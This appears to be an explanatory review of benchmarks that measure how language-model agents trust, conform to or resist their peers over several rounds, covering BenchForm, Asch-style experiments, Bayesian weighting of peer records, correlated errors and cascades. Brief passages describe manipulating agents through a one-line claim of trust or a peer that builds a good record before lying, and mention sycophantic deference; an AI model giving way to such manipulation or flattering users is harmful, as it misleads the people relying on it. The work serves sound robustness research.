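# Benchmarks for Trust and Social Influence Among Language Model Agents Over Several Rounds

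## What do these benchmarks test?

These benchmarks place a language model among other agents, show it their answers, and record how its own answer changes. Some of the other agents are usually right and some are usually wrong, and the model can often work out which from earlier rounds. A good score should go to a model that weighs each agent's answer by that agent's record, not to one that never changes its answer, since the other agents are sometimes right when it is wrong.

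A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. It becomes an agent when developers add software that lets it use tools and carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. In a multi-agent system, several such agents, often copies of one model in different roles, exchange messages. One reason to use several agents is that a single model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) cite this limit as a reason single agents fail at long tasks. Researchers have tried using teams of agents to build software, do scientific research and run companies.

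The other motive is that several agents looking at the same evidence might catch one another's mistakes. This works only to the extent that their judgements are independent, and in a multi-agent system one agent's output is another's input. Suppose one agent misreads a delivery date in a contract, and a second plans around the wrong date. A third agent, checking the plan, sees that the other two agree on the date and approves it. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* that a single flawed response can spread from agent to agent in this way and compromise the whole system.

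Some evidence suggests that groups of agents are easily swayed. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model the same institutional decision (whether to approve, block or refer a case), first in private and then with a few public comments that hinted at a wrong choice without reporting any vote. All nine models were less accurate after seeing the comments. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points for Gemini-3.5-Flash, the newest model, and by 48 for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. In 47% of Qwen's scenarios, the group went from at least three correct agents out of four to one or none. Every agent saw the same prewritten comments, so the experiment measures how readily agents follow a bad hint, but not how often agents would give one themselves.

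### One trial, step by step

The usual test is a quiz. The model being tested is called the subject model, and the other agents are called its peers. The peers are often scripted, meaning that the experimenter, not a model, decides their answers.

In an invented trial, the subject model first answers a question alone: which planet has the shortest day, Earth, Jupiter, Saturn or Neptune? It correctly picks Jupiter. The experimenter then shows it an interaction history, here a record of five earlier questions with the correct answers and those given by the subject model and its three peers. The subject model got three of the five right. Finally, it sees the peers' answers to the planet question and answers it again.

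| Peer | Right in earlier rounds | Same answer as the subject model in earlier rounds | Answer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Jupiter |
| B | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Saturn |
| C | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Saturn |

Two peers answer Saturn and one answers Jupiter, but the peers' records favor Jupiter. The peer that answers Jupiter is the only one without a mistake, and Peer C, which answers Saturn, has done no better than chance. The subject model should therefore keep its answer, Jupiter. Switching to Saturn would be a harmful revision, which is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one.

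If the subject model's first answer in this trial had been Saturn, the same table would be a reason to change, and moving to Jupiter would be a beneficial revision. A model that never changes its answer passes the first version of the trial but fails this one, and a model that always sides with the majority fails both. These benchmarks are meant to test social robustness, which is the ability to keep correct answers under misleading influence while still learning from peers who are right.

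The experimenter can vary nearly every part of this setup: how often each peer was right, whether the prompt introduces a peer as an expert or a novice, how many peers there are, whether they agree with one another, and how many earlier rounds the history contains. Scripts let the experimenter change one of these and hold the rest fixed. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, a benchmark that uses six unanimous peers by default and compares histories of one to five rounds. Unlike in the invented trial, the subject model in BenchForm is not told which earlier answers were correct, so it can judge its peers only by checking their answers against its own reasoning.

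The experimenter records the subject model's answers before and after it sees its peers' responses. Accuracy is the simplest way to summarize these answers, but it can hide most of the changes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions alone and gets 70 right. After it sees its peers' responses, 56 of those 70 answers are still right, and 12 of the 30 wrong answers have become right. Accuracy has fallen only from 70% to 68%, which suggests that the peers had little influence, even though the model made 14 harmful revisions and 12 beneficial ones.

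Two further measures show this. Resistance is the share of initially correct answers that stay correct, 80% in this example. Utility, as KAIROS (the quiz benchmark of Song and colleagues) calls it, is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct, here 40%. For trials in which peers mislead, BenchForm reports the complement of resistance, here 20%, as a conformity rate. None of these measures takes the peers' records into account. To find out whether a model used the records, an experimenter has to compare trials that differ only in the records.

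### Four things called trust

Papers in this field use the word "trust" for quantities that can rank the same peers in opposite orders. Reliability is how often a peer is right. Rapport is how often a peer has agreed with the subject model, whether or not either was right. The subject model answered three of five questions correctly. Peer A answered all five correctly, so it is more reliable than Peer B, which repeated the subject model's answers, including the two mistakes. But Peer B has the higher rapport, because it agreed with the subject model all five times and Peer A agreed only three times.

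The difference matters for reading results, because KAIROS builds its trust levels out of past agreement with the subject model. A highly trusted peer there is a peer with high rapport, and its reliability depends on how often the subject model was right in the first place. (Buyl and colleagues use "rapport" in its everyday sense, for friendly small talk between agents.)

Stated trust is a level, rank or credential that the prompt assigns to a peer. In some trials, Buyl and colleagues changed the subject model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to describe an existing relationship with the other agent, such as a long collaboration. No track record supported the description. An experimenter or an attacker can add such a claim with one line of text.

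Behavioural trust is trust that an observer can infer from how an agent acts when its choices have consequences. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) introduces a survival game in which checking a teammate's work costs a coin and relying on a wrong answer can be fatal, so an agent that stops checking accepts the risk that its teammate is wrong.

Asking a model whether it trusts another agent does not replace any of these. Buyl and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 a psychological questionnaire designed for people in close relationships. They also measured how much money each model would invest with the other agent and how easily that agent could persuade it. The questionnaire scores had either little correlation or a strong negative correlation with the behaviour. All three models are dated now, but a newer model can just as easily express trust without acting on it.

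The central question is whether a model's behavioural trust follows its peers' reliability, even when rapport or stated trust would lead it to act differently.

### Conformity in people and in models

Conformity means giving up one's own answer for the one that peers give. The template for testing it comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on people. Asch seated seven to nine male college students in a classroom and had them say aloud, in turn, which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one were his accomplices, and the real subject spoke near the end. According to *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), the accomplices unanimously named a line that was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches on 12 of the 18 trials. They answered correctly on the other six, which gave them a small track record. Asch (1956) writes in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* that he hoped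 these correct answers would make the majority seem trustworthy.

The 123 subjects answered incorrectly on 36.8% of the critical trials, compared with 0.7% for 37 students who judged the same lines without a group. Of the 123 subjects, 29 never gave in to the group and six gave in every time.

Larger majorities led to more errors, but only up to about three people. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and a majority of fifteen led to no more errors than three did. Unanimity mattered more than size. A single partner who gave the right answers cut errors to a quarter of their level against a unanimous majority. In a variant close to the later tests on models, the rest of the group began by answering correctly and then gradually switched to wrong answers. Subjects resisted as long as anyone still agreed with them, and their errors rose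 abruptly once no one did.

Asch himself stressed that most answers on the critical trials were independent and that the lines in front of the subjects influenced them more than the group did. Retellings often leave out the independent answers, as *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology's picture of human nature, points out. It puts them at roughly 68%. Later studies have replicated the conformity effect. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, found an error rate of 33% among people they recruited on the campus of the University of Bern, and 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications with an average error rate of 25%.

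BenchForm takes the unanimous group, the subject who answers last, and the absence of feedback from Asch's experiments, but it uses harder questions. Asch chose a task that people almost never get wrong alone, so that any error under pressure could be attributed to the group. Weng and colleagues drew their questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, because research on people links harder tasks to more conformity. A model gets many such questions wrong by itself. When it is unsure and six peers agree, their agreement may be real evidence, so going along with them is not obviously a fault.

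Psychologists have distinguished two kinds of social influence since 1955, when *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, by Deutsch and Gerard, identified both in Asch's conformity experiments. Normative influence is pressure to meet others' expectations, for instance to avoid ridicule. Informational influence is accepting what others report as evidence about reality.

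Deutsch and Gerard repeated the line task with 101 students, over two series with 12 misleading trials each. Subjects who sat face to face with three accomplices made an average of 7.1 socially influenced errors. Subjects who sat behind partitions, pressed buttons and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' choices made 5.9. The average rose to 12.5 when the experimenters added a normative force by telling these anonymous subjects that they belonged to a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. Even without a team, anonymous subjects erred more than people who judge alone, and Deutsch and Gerard concluded that they were treating the others' answers as information. As an example of influence with almost nothing normative in it, they described someone who judges two lines by eye, then gets a different reading from an instrument that has never been wrong, and so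 has good reason to reconsider.

Normative influence cannot be ruled out in language models, because they learned from human writing and may reproduce human habits of deference even without classmates who could embarrass them. A changed answer looks the same whether the influence was normative or informational, but peers' track records can help distinguish the two. Informational influence should grow with a peer's reliability, whereas a habit of going along with the group could be just as strong when the group has a poor record. Deutsch and Gerard made a related point about people in a footnote, where they trace group members' trust in one another's judgements partly to experience of how reliable those judgements have been.

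In their study, anonymous subjects who first wrote down their own answer, signed the sheet and handed it in made 1.4 errors, against 5.9 for those who wrote nothing down. If models behave at all similarly, the results of the basic trial will depend on whether the second prompt reminds the subject model of its first answer.

Sycophancy, or deference to the user, is a different tendency that can produce the same change of answer, even with no peers present. The two are hard to separate when a test puts the peers' answers in the user's message. Buyl and colleagues suspect that sycophancy explains much of the trust expressed in their models' questionnaire answers.

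### What "several rounds" can mean

BenchForm and KAIROS present the earlier rounds as text. The subject model receives one long prompt containing the history and the current question, and learns about its peers only from this record. This gives the experimenter great control, since editing the text is enough to turn a peer's good record into a bad one. However, a peer's past failures never had any consequences for the model.

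Repeated games with memory come closer to experience. Chen has three copies of the subject model and one scripted teammate play a sequence of games, and the models carry a summary of each game into the next. To measure the effect of this history, Chen compares their behavior with that of a memoryless version of the same model, which plays every game as if it were the first. No one announces that the scripted teammate was wrong. An agent has to infer it from conflicting endorsements or from the death of a player who relied on the wrong answer, so the evidence depends partly on the subject model's own choices.

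The third possibility is live discussion, in which each agent writes its next message after reading what the others have just written. Buyl and colleagues compare three-turn live conversations between two copies of one model with prewritten conversations of the same length. *Phantom Consensus* involves four working models but is not a live discussion, because the comments they read are fixed. It also has no later round in which the models could learn who deserved to be believed. In a live discussion, the evidence the subject model sees differs from run to run, and a peer's wrong answer may result from something the subject model itself wrote earlier.

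## How much should a peer's reliability count?

A revision is justified if the evidence the subject model had at the time supported it, even if the new answer turns out to be wrong. For example, a model decides well when it replaces an uncertain guess with the answer of a peer that has an excellent record, even if the peer is wrong in that instance. In simple cases, experimenters can use probability theory to calculate exactly which revisions are justified and compare the model's revisions with the result.

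### The rule for two options

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the subject model gives A a probability of 0.70 before it sees any other answer. The odds on A are then 7 to 3. Now a peer says B. If this peer is right 90% of the time, whichever option is correct, it says B in 10% of the cases where A is correct and in 90% of the cases where B is. Its answer is nine times as likely if B is correct, so the odds on A should shrink by a factor of nine. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

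posterior odds on A = prior odds on A × P(peer says B, if A is correct) / P(peer says B, if B is correct)

"Prior" and "posterior" mean before and after the peer's answer, and the fraction is the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 1/9, so the odds on A become 7 to 27. The probability of A falls to about 0.21, so the subject model should switch to B.

If several peers are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Peers are independent if, for a given correct answer, a mistake by one of them (or by the subject model) doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

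| Who says B | Factor applied to the odds on A | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 0.70 |
| One peer who is right 90% of the time | 1/9 | 0.21 |
| One peer who is right 60% of the time | 2/3 | 0.61 |
| Three independent 60% peers | 8/27 | 0.41 |
| Three 60% peers, two of whom copy the third | 2/3 | 0.61 |
| One peer who is right 10% of the time | 9 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the peer that is wrong nine times out of ten is as informative as one that is right nine times out of ten, because there are only two options and its choice of one is strong evidence for the other. A peer that is right half the time provides no information.

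A single peer should overturn the subject model's answer only if the peer's reliability exceeds the subject model's own confidence, which is 0.70 here. A peer reliable enough to overturn one model's answer may therefore not be reliable enough to overturn a more confident model's. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests of nine models and across a wide range of reliabilities, the same source helped a model on questions it would probably get wrong alone and harmed it on questions it would probably get right.

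For one kind of source that was right 80% of the time, never consulting it lowered accuracy by between 0.18 and 0.35 compared with choosing case by case, while always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 0.095.

The rule also needs the 0.70 to be accurate. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models against the same two-option rule. They asked models for the latitudes of cities, measured each model's confidence from its output probabilities, and then showed it an answer from another model with a stated accuracy. The models, all older ones such as Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, gave opposing advice too much weight compared with agreeing advice. They also changed their answers less often when they could see them. Gemma 3 12B switched in 13.1% of trials when the prompt displayed its first answer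 and in 32.5% when the prompt hid it. Seeing its own earlier answer gives a model little evidence about a city's latitude, so the rule doesn't justify a gap of that size.

### Learning reliability from a record

The reliabilities so far were given, but in a benchmark with an interaction history, the subject model has to estimate them. The usual tool is the beta distribution, a probability distribution over reliabilities from 0 to 1. Suppose all reliabilities are equally likely at the start (a uniform prior). After a peer has answered *s* of *n* questions correctly, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *n* − *s* + 1. Its mean, (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), is the probability that the peer's next answer is right.

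A peer with five right out of five therefore gets an estimated reliability of 6/7, or about 0.86, and a peer with four out of five gets 5/7, or about 0.71. In the worked example, the probability of A falls from 0.70 to 0.28 if the first peer says B, and to 0.48, close to a toss-up, if the second peer says B instead. With a peer who got three out of five right, it falls only to 0.64. One or two mistakes in a short history can thus decide whether the subject model should switch.

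The estimate for a perfect record stays below 1 because a peer can get five answers in a row right by luck. A peer with 60% accuracy does so 8% of the time. Under the uniform prior, a peer with a perfect record needs eight answers before the estimate reaches 0.90.

With so few rounds, the starting assumption also matters. Someone who expects most peers to be near 50% might start with parameters of 2 and 2 instead of 1 and 1. Four out of five then gives 0.67, which is below the subject model's confidence of 0.70, so the model should keep A, whereas the uniform prior slightly favors B. Both assumptions are defensible, and five rounds, the longest history in BenchForm, are too few to show which is better. An experimenter who marks either choice as an error is therefore penalizing the model for its prior.

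Extreme records avoid the problem. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song et al., 2026) gives the subject model a five-round history in which one peer is always right and the other always wrong. The estimated reliabilities are 6/7 and 1/7, and the ranking is the same under any prior that is identical for both peers. This cleanly tests whether a model notices a record at all, but it can't show whether the model gives a middling record the right weight.

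Longer interactions allow finer estimates of a peer's reliability. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a memory for tracking advisers' reliability. Its running estimates for six advisers fell as misleading information made the advisers less accurate.

All this assumes feedback on past answers, which BenchForm does not provide. Suppose a subject model gets 60% of two-option questions right. An independent peer that is right 90% of the time will agree with it on only 58% of questions (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). A peer that flips a coin will agree on 50%, and one that copies the subject model will agree on all of them. Ranking peers by rapport would therefore put the copier first. Easy questions help distinguish the reliable peer from the coin-flipper, because the subject model's own answers to them are usually right. If it gets 95% of them right, the reliable peer will agree with it on 86% and the coin-flipper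 still on 50%.

### When peers are not independent

Three copies of one answer count as one piece of evidence, so the copying peers in the table leave the probability of A at 0.61. The subject model usually does not know whether its peers copied. Suppose it considers copying and independent work equally likely before it hears their answers. If all three 60% peers then say B, the probability of A should fall to 0.57. This is above 0.51, the midpoint between the copying and independent results, because independent 60% peers often disagree and copying peers never do, which makes unanimity a sign of copying.

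Whether peers answered independently affects how to interpret a test with a unanimous group. If BenchForm's six peers were independent and each right 60% of the time, their agreement on B would lower the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.17, and switching to B would be correct. If five of them had copied the sixth, the probability of A would fall only to 0.61. Unless the prompt explains how the peers reached their answers, a model that switches may have assumed that they were independent.

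Peers can also share mistakes without copying each other, for instance because they learned from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if errors were random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies and architectures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On those questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905.

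A common summary of such overlap is the effective number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It equals *n* when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language model judges pick the better of two responses and found a correlation of 0.21, so the ten carried about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were far more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, so they carried only about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

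Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number of judges can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about five for a correlation of 0.21. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the equivalent result for the variance of a vote. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. On one of their datasets, the three frontier judges had higher majority accuracy than a mixed group of eleven, even though the mixed group had the higher effective number.

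Conversation can remove agents' initial independence. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small open model debate for twelve rounds. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, the three together ended up equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model. Copies that reconsidered their answers for twelve rounds without seeing one another's were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

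### Information cascades

Agents can lose their independence even if each of them reasons perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how, using a model in which people choose in turn between two options. Each person's private clue points to the better option with the same probability, somewhat above one half. Each person also sees what earlier people chose, but not their clues.

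The first person follows her clue, so her choice reveals it. If the second person's clue agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out, and in the simplest version he follows his own. Suppose both choose B. The third person can infer two clues for B, which outweigh a single clue for A, so she chooses B whatever her own clue is. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her clue, which leaves the fourth person in the same position, and everyone from then on chooses B too. This is called an information cascade. People rationally ignore their private evidence, so others can't learn it from their choices.

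If each clue is right 60% of the time, the cascade settles on the better option only about 69% of the time, according to a formula in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). A longer queue doesn't improve those odds. If everyone could see the earlier clues, and not just the earlier choices, a long enough queue would almost certainly settle on the better option.

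Suppose the subject model from the worked example answers after ten such agents, all of which chose B. Counting them as ten independent 60% peers would lower the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.04. But only the first two choices carried any evidence, and two 60% clues leave A at 0.51, so the subject model should just barely keep its answer. Because cascades rest on so little evidence, one modestly informative new fact can reverse them.

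A wrong consensus therefore doesn't prove that any agent gave in to pressure. The model assumes that agents see only one another's choices, but language models often exchange their reasons too, which could reveal their private evidence if they report it faithfully.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose the subject model is right 70% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.70. It faces a 90% peer in half the trials and a 60% peer in the other half. A model that never changes its answer scores 70%, and one that always adopts the peer's answer scores 75%. A model that follows the 90% peer and ignores the 60% peer scores 80%. A test in which every peer is wrong would give the model that never changes a perfect resistance score, while a test with only helpful peers would overrate the model that always adopts the peer's answer. A benchmark therefore needs both misleading and helpful peers,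 with records that indicate which is which, to distinguish either of these models from one that weighs records.

Even then, resistance and utility have no fixed ideal value. With the 90% peer, the best policy is to adopt its answer every time, which gives 90% resistance and 90% utility. With the 60% peer, the best policy is never to change, which gives 100% resistance and zero utility. A low utility score can therefore reflect good judgement, and an agent that follows a good peer will still make some harmful revisions.

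### Where the simple rule stops

Most quizzes have more than two options. If there are four, and a peer's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong ones, its answer favors the option it names over each alternative by a factor of 3*r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is its reliability. For a 60% peer, the factor is 4.5, up from 1.5 with two options, because the peer rarely picks any particular wrong option. A 25% peer is useless, and a 10% peer's answer is only weak evidence against the option it names and doesn't show which of the others is right. When errors cluster on one tempting wrong option, as Kim and colleagues found they do, a vote for that option is weaker evidence. If all of a 60% peer's mistakes land there, the factor falls back to 1.5.

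In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, against this four-option standard. Both moved substantially toward a suggested answer even when the prompt said its source was right 25% of the time, or never. They moved away from an option when the prompt said it was not the answer, so they could use negative evidence but didn't infer it from the source's stated accuracy.

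Suppose the subject model had first answered Saturn to the planet question in the invented trial. Its own record of three out of five gives a factor of 4 for Saturn, Peer B's identical record gives another 4, and Peer C's one out of five gives 1.2. Multiplied together, these come to 19.2, slightly more than the 18 that Peer A's perfect record gives Jupiter. But Peer B had repeated all the subject model's earlier answers, including both mistakes, so its vote is probably not independent. Without that vote, Jupiter leads by 18 to 4.8, so the case for switching depends on recognizing that Peer B's agreement adds almost no evidence.

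Reliability can also vary by subject. A peer who is right on 95% of mathematics questions and 45% of legal ones has an overall record of 70% on an even mix, which is misleading for both subjects. Keeping a separate record for each subject solves this, but a five-round history then provides only two or three rounds per subject. In one scenario from *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), a software update changes a partner's performance on only one type of job, and results from another type provide no evidence about the change. Chu and Huang also penalize both checking and errors, so the best action depends on those penalties as well as on which answer is more likely to be right.

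Finally, a peer may have a reason to mislead. A 90% record earned when nothing was at stake is weak evidence of the peer's reliability when it gains by having others believe B. If it would say B regardless of the truth, the likelihood ratio is 1 and A should stay at 0.70. Guo and colleagues found that their models still moved slightly toward an answer that the prompt attributed to an openly malicious source. A patient adversary is harder to handle because it can answer honestly until it has built a good record, then lie only when it benefits.

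## What happens when peers who were right turn wrong?

In 2025, Weng and colleagues used BenchForm to test twelve language models in this situation. On average, the models were only somewhat more likely to adopt a wrong answer from peers who had been right in earlier rounds than from peers with no history. A history of wrong answers had a much larger effect, and models often rejected correct answers from peers with that history.

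The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The design still matters because later researchers have built on it and retested its remedies. *Trust the Eye or the Crowd*, by Miao, Zhou and colleagues, introduced MM-BenchForm, a conformity benchmark for models that also process images.

### The five protocols

BenchForm contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions from 13 tasks. Some tasks require logic, such as working out who holds which gift after several swaps. Others depend on language or taste, such as picking the more sarcastic of two sentences or recommending a film. Each model answers every question under five protocols. In one it answers alone, and in the other four it answers after six peers who all give the same answer.

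| Protocol | Peers in earlier rounds | Peers in the final round | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No peers | No peers | 69% |
| Correct Guidance | No earlier rounds | Right | 80% |
| Wrong Guidance | No earlier rounds | Wrong | 57% |
| Trust | Right | Wrong | 53% |
| Doubt | Wrong | Right | 40% |

The accuracies are averages over the largest model from each of five families: Gemma2-27B, Llama3-70B, Qwen2-72B, GPT-4o and Llama3.1-405B. Trust and Doubt use five earlier rounds by default.

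The conformity rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. It averaged 23.5% under Wrong Guidance, 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt. Under Correct Guidance, "conformity rate" refers to utility instead, which averaged 48%. The independence rate is the share of initially right answers that stay right under both Trust and Doubt. Among the five models, it ranged from 28.0% for Gemma2-27B to 57.6% for Qwen2-72B.

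The name "conformity rate" is misleading under Doubt because the peers are right in the final round, so a model that goes from right to wrong has moved away from the group. Weng and colleagues conclude from the high rate that models come to doubt their peers more readily than to trust them.

The effect of a good record also varied greatly between models. Compared with Wrong Guidance, Trust raised the conformity rate from 14.7% to 44.4% for Llama3-70B and from 24.4% to 37.9% for GPT-4o. It hardly changed the rate for Qwen2-72B and lowered the rate for Gemma2-27B from 39.7% to 28.4%.

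Each protocol uses a fresh prompt that doesn't remind the model of the answer it gave alone. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, so a few answers would have changed even with the same prompt. The conformity rate doesn't subtract these changes.

### Resistance or contradiction?

Llama3.1-70B had the lowest conformity rate under Wrong Guidance, 9.2%. Weng and colleagues describe this as marked resistance to outside guidance, but the model's accuracy suggests that it tended to go against its peers even when they were right. It scored 64% alone, 74% when all six peers were wrong and 45% when all six were right. On a two-option task about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, it scored 58% alone, 97% with wrong peers and 8% with right ones, so it was mostly picking the option its peers had not picked.

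*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) uses an old distinction from psychology between independence, which means judging each claim on its merits, and anticonformity, which means refusing to go along with the group. The two lead to different behavior only when the peers are right.

### What the history can teach

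With no feedback on earlier answers, the subject model has to judge its peers by comparing their answers with its own, which helps only if it is good at the questions. On Web of Lies, a two-option task about who is telling the truth, the models scored between 48% and 58% alone, which is close to chance, so their own answers would be almost no help in judging their peers.

In the prompt, each earlier round ends with an answer attributed to "you", the subject model. The experimenters wrote this answer in advance, so it may differ from what the model would have answered. In the sample prompts that Weng and colleagues published, it is correct under both Trust and Doubt, so the peers agree with "you" in every earlier Trust round and disagree with "you" in every earlier Doubt round. Reliability and rapport therefore always go together, and we can't tell from the results which one influenced the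 model.

Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, and the models may have done that here instead of judging their peers. The Trust history contains five examples of the subject model giving the same answer as its peers, and the Doubt history contains five examples of it giving a different one. Continuing either pattern in the final round always leads to a wrong answer.

The effect was strong on Hyperbaton, a task that asks which of two sentences has its adjectives in the right order. Seven of the twelve models scored between 69% and 77% alone but below 4% under Doubt. Guessing would have given them about 50%. They scored lower because they almost always picked the sentence that no peer had picked, rather than just ignoring their peers.

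Good inference could produce the same reversal, because on a two-option question, an answer from a peer that has always been wrong is evidence for the other option. A model with a confidence of 0.70 in its answer should switch if even one peer that has been wrong five times out of five agrees with it. Doubt counts this switch as a failure.

In one published Doubt example, the question was which gift Claire held after three swaps, and all six peers correctly answered purple. Llama3-70B answered blue. When the experimenters asked why, it worked through the swaps and arrived at purple, yet it still called its peers' answer incorrect and said it would choose black. This is hard to explain as careful use of the peers' track record.

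The experimenters asked models the same kind of question in cases that BenchForm counts as conformity. Llama3-70B acknowledged its peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B did so in 7 of 260. These figures are hard to interpret because they include Doubt cases, in which a model that denies having conformed may be right.

### Longer records and smaller majorities

Weng and colleagues found that conformity mostly increased with the number of earlier rounds. Llama3-70B's conformity rate under Trust was 33.9% after one round and 44.4% after five. They suggest that longer interactions may impair independent thinking. But a longer record of always being right is also better evidence that peers are reliable, so a model that weighs this record should follow them more often.

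GPT-4o's results fit this explanation less well. Its conformity rate was 24.4% with no history, 37.7% after one round of Trust and 37.9% after five, so four more rounds of correct answers from every peer added almost nothing to the effect of the first.

To test smaller majorities under Trust, the experimenters reversed the roles of some peers, so that they were wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the final one. With the peers split three against three, GPT-4o's conformity rate was 17.3%, less than half the rate with six unanimous peers. Yet on a two-option question, the peers' records are equally strong evidence for the wrong answer in both cases, because a peer who has always been wrong choosing A is as good a reason to choose B as a peer who has always been right choosing B. GPT-4o seems to have given more weight to the number of peers on each side than to their records.

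A single dissenter sometimes increased conformity. When one of the six peers disagreed with the majority under Trust, the conformity rate rose from about 30% to 40% for Qwen2-72B and from 15.3% to 29.7% for Llama3.1-405B. In Asch's experiments, a partner who gave right answers greatly reduced subjects' errors. But BenchForm's dissenter had been wrong in every earlier round, so its disagreement was no reason to doubt the majority. If the subject model suspected the other five of copying one another, the dissenter gave it a new reason to believe them.

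### Two remedies and later tests of them

Weng and colleagues tried two ways to reduce conformity. The first was a persona, a system prompt describing the subject model as a thoughtful and independent thinker who checks others' answers but is open to agreeing when they are correct. The second was reflection, a follow-up message asking the model to re-evaluate its answer and prioritize its own judgement. The persona raised GPT-4o's independence rate from 55.4% to 74.6%, and reflection raised it to 84.6%. But with reflection, Qwen2-72B's conformity rate under Trust rose from 30.5% to 45.0%.

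The persona that produced these gains also reduced the share of Llama3.1-405B's initial mistakes that correct peers fixed, from 29.0% to 13.2%. BenchForm treats this drop as an improvement because it counts learning from correct peers as conformity too.

Hussain and Nielbo tested the persona and reflection in 23 open-weight models, with no interaction history. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the persona raised resistance by 4.5 percentage points but lowered receptivity, their name for utility, by 9.5. Reflection raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Their version of reflection fits into a single prompt, so the original might do better. But Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found a similar trade-off with a separate reflection step in four small models. Reflection reduced harmful revisions under unanimously wrong peers from 63.9% to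 41.2%, but it also reduced beneficial revisions under unanimously right peers from 52.7% to 33.4%. It mainly sent the models back to their first answers, whether or not those were right.

BenchForm's prompts required models to give only an answer, without reasoning. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), telling models to reason step by step reduced conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. By itself, this drop could be another shift toward stubbornness, and Qu and colleagues found that reasoning also suppressed beneficial revisions. Hussain and Nielbo found an exception in MMLU subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can often derive the answer. In these subjects, reasoning raised both resistance, by 7.2 points, and receptivity, by 9.6 points. They separated these subjects from the rest after seeing a similar pattern across datasets, so the result needs confirmation with new data.

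Later work also complicates BenchForm's finding that larger models tended to have higher independence rates. Those larger models were usually more accurate too. Across the models Hussain and Nielbo tested, more accurate models conformed less on MMLU (a correlation of −0.64), while the number of active parameters was almost uncorrelated with conformity (0.01).

Accuracy matters partly because more of a weaker model's correct answers are lucky guesses. GPT-4o scored 55% alone on Web of Lies. If it knew some answers and flipped a coin for the rest, it knew only about 10%, and roughly four in five of its correct answers were luck. A model that drops a lucky guess when six peers disagree isn't giving up something it knew. To reduce this problem, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at MMLU answers that a model had kept when one wrong peer disagreed. Four unanimous wrong peers overturned 14.7%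 of these answers, compared with 73.4% of the others.

### Inference or deference?

Following the peers under Trust is often the right decision. On a two-option question, even one peer with five right answers out of five should change the subject model's answer unless the model's confidence is above 0.86, and BenchForm has six such peers. Chen treats similar reliance as a sign that trust has formed. In that study, the four most capable of six frontier models cut their checks on a consistently reliable partner by about 60–85%. A model that weighed its peers' records well could therefore have a high conformity rate under Trust and a low independence rate, while a model that ignored its peers entirely would have an independence rate of 100%.

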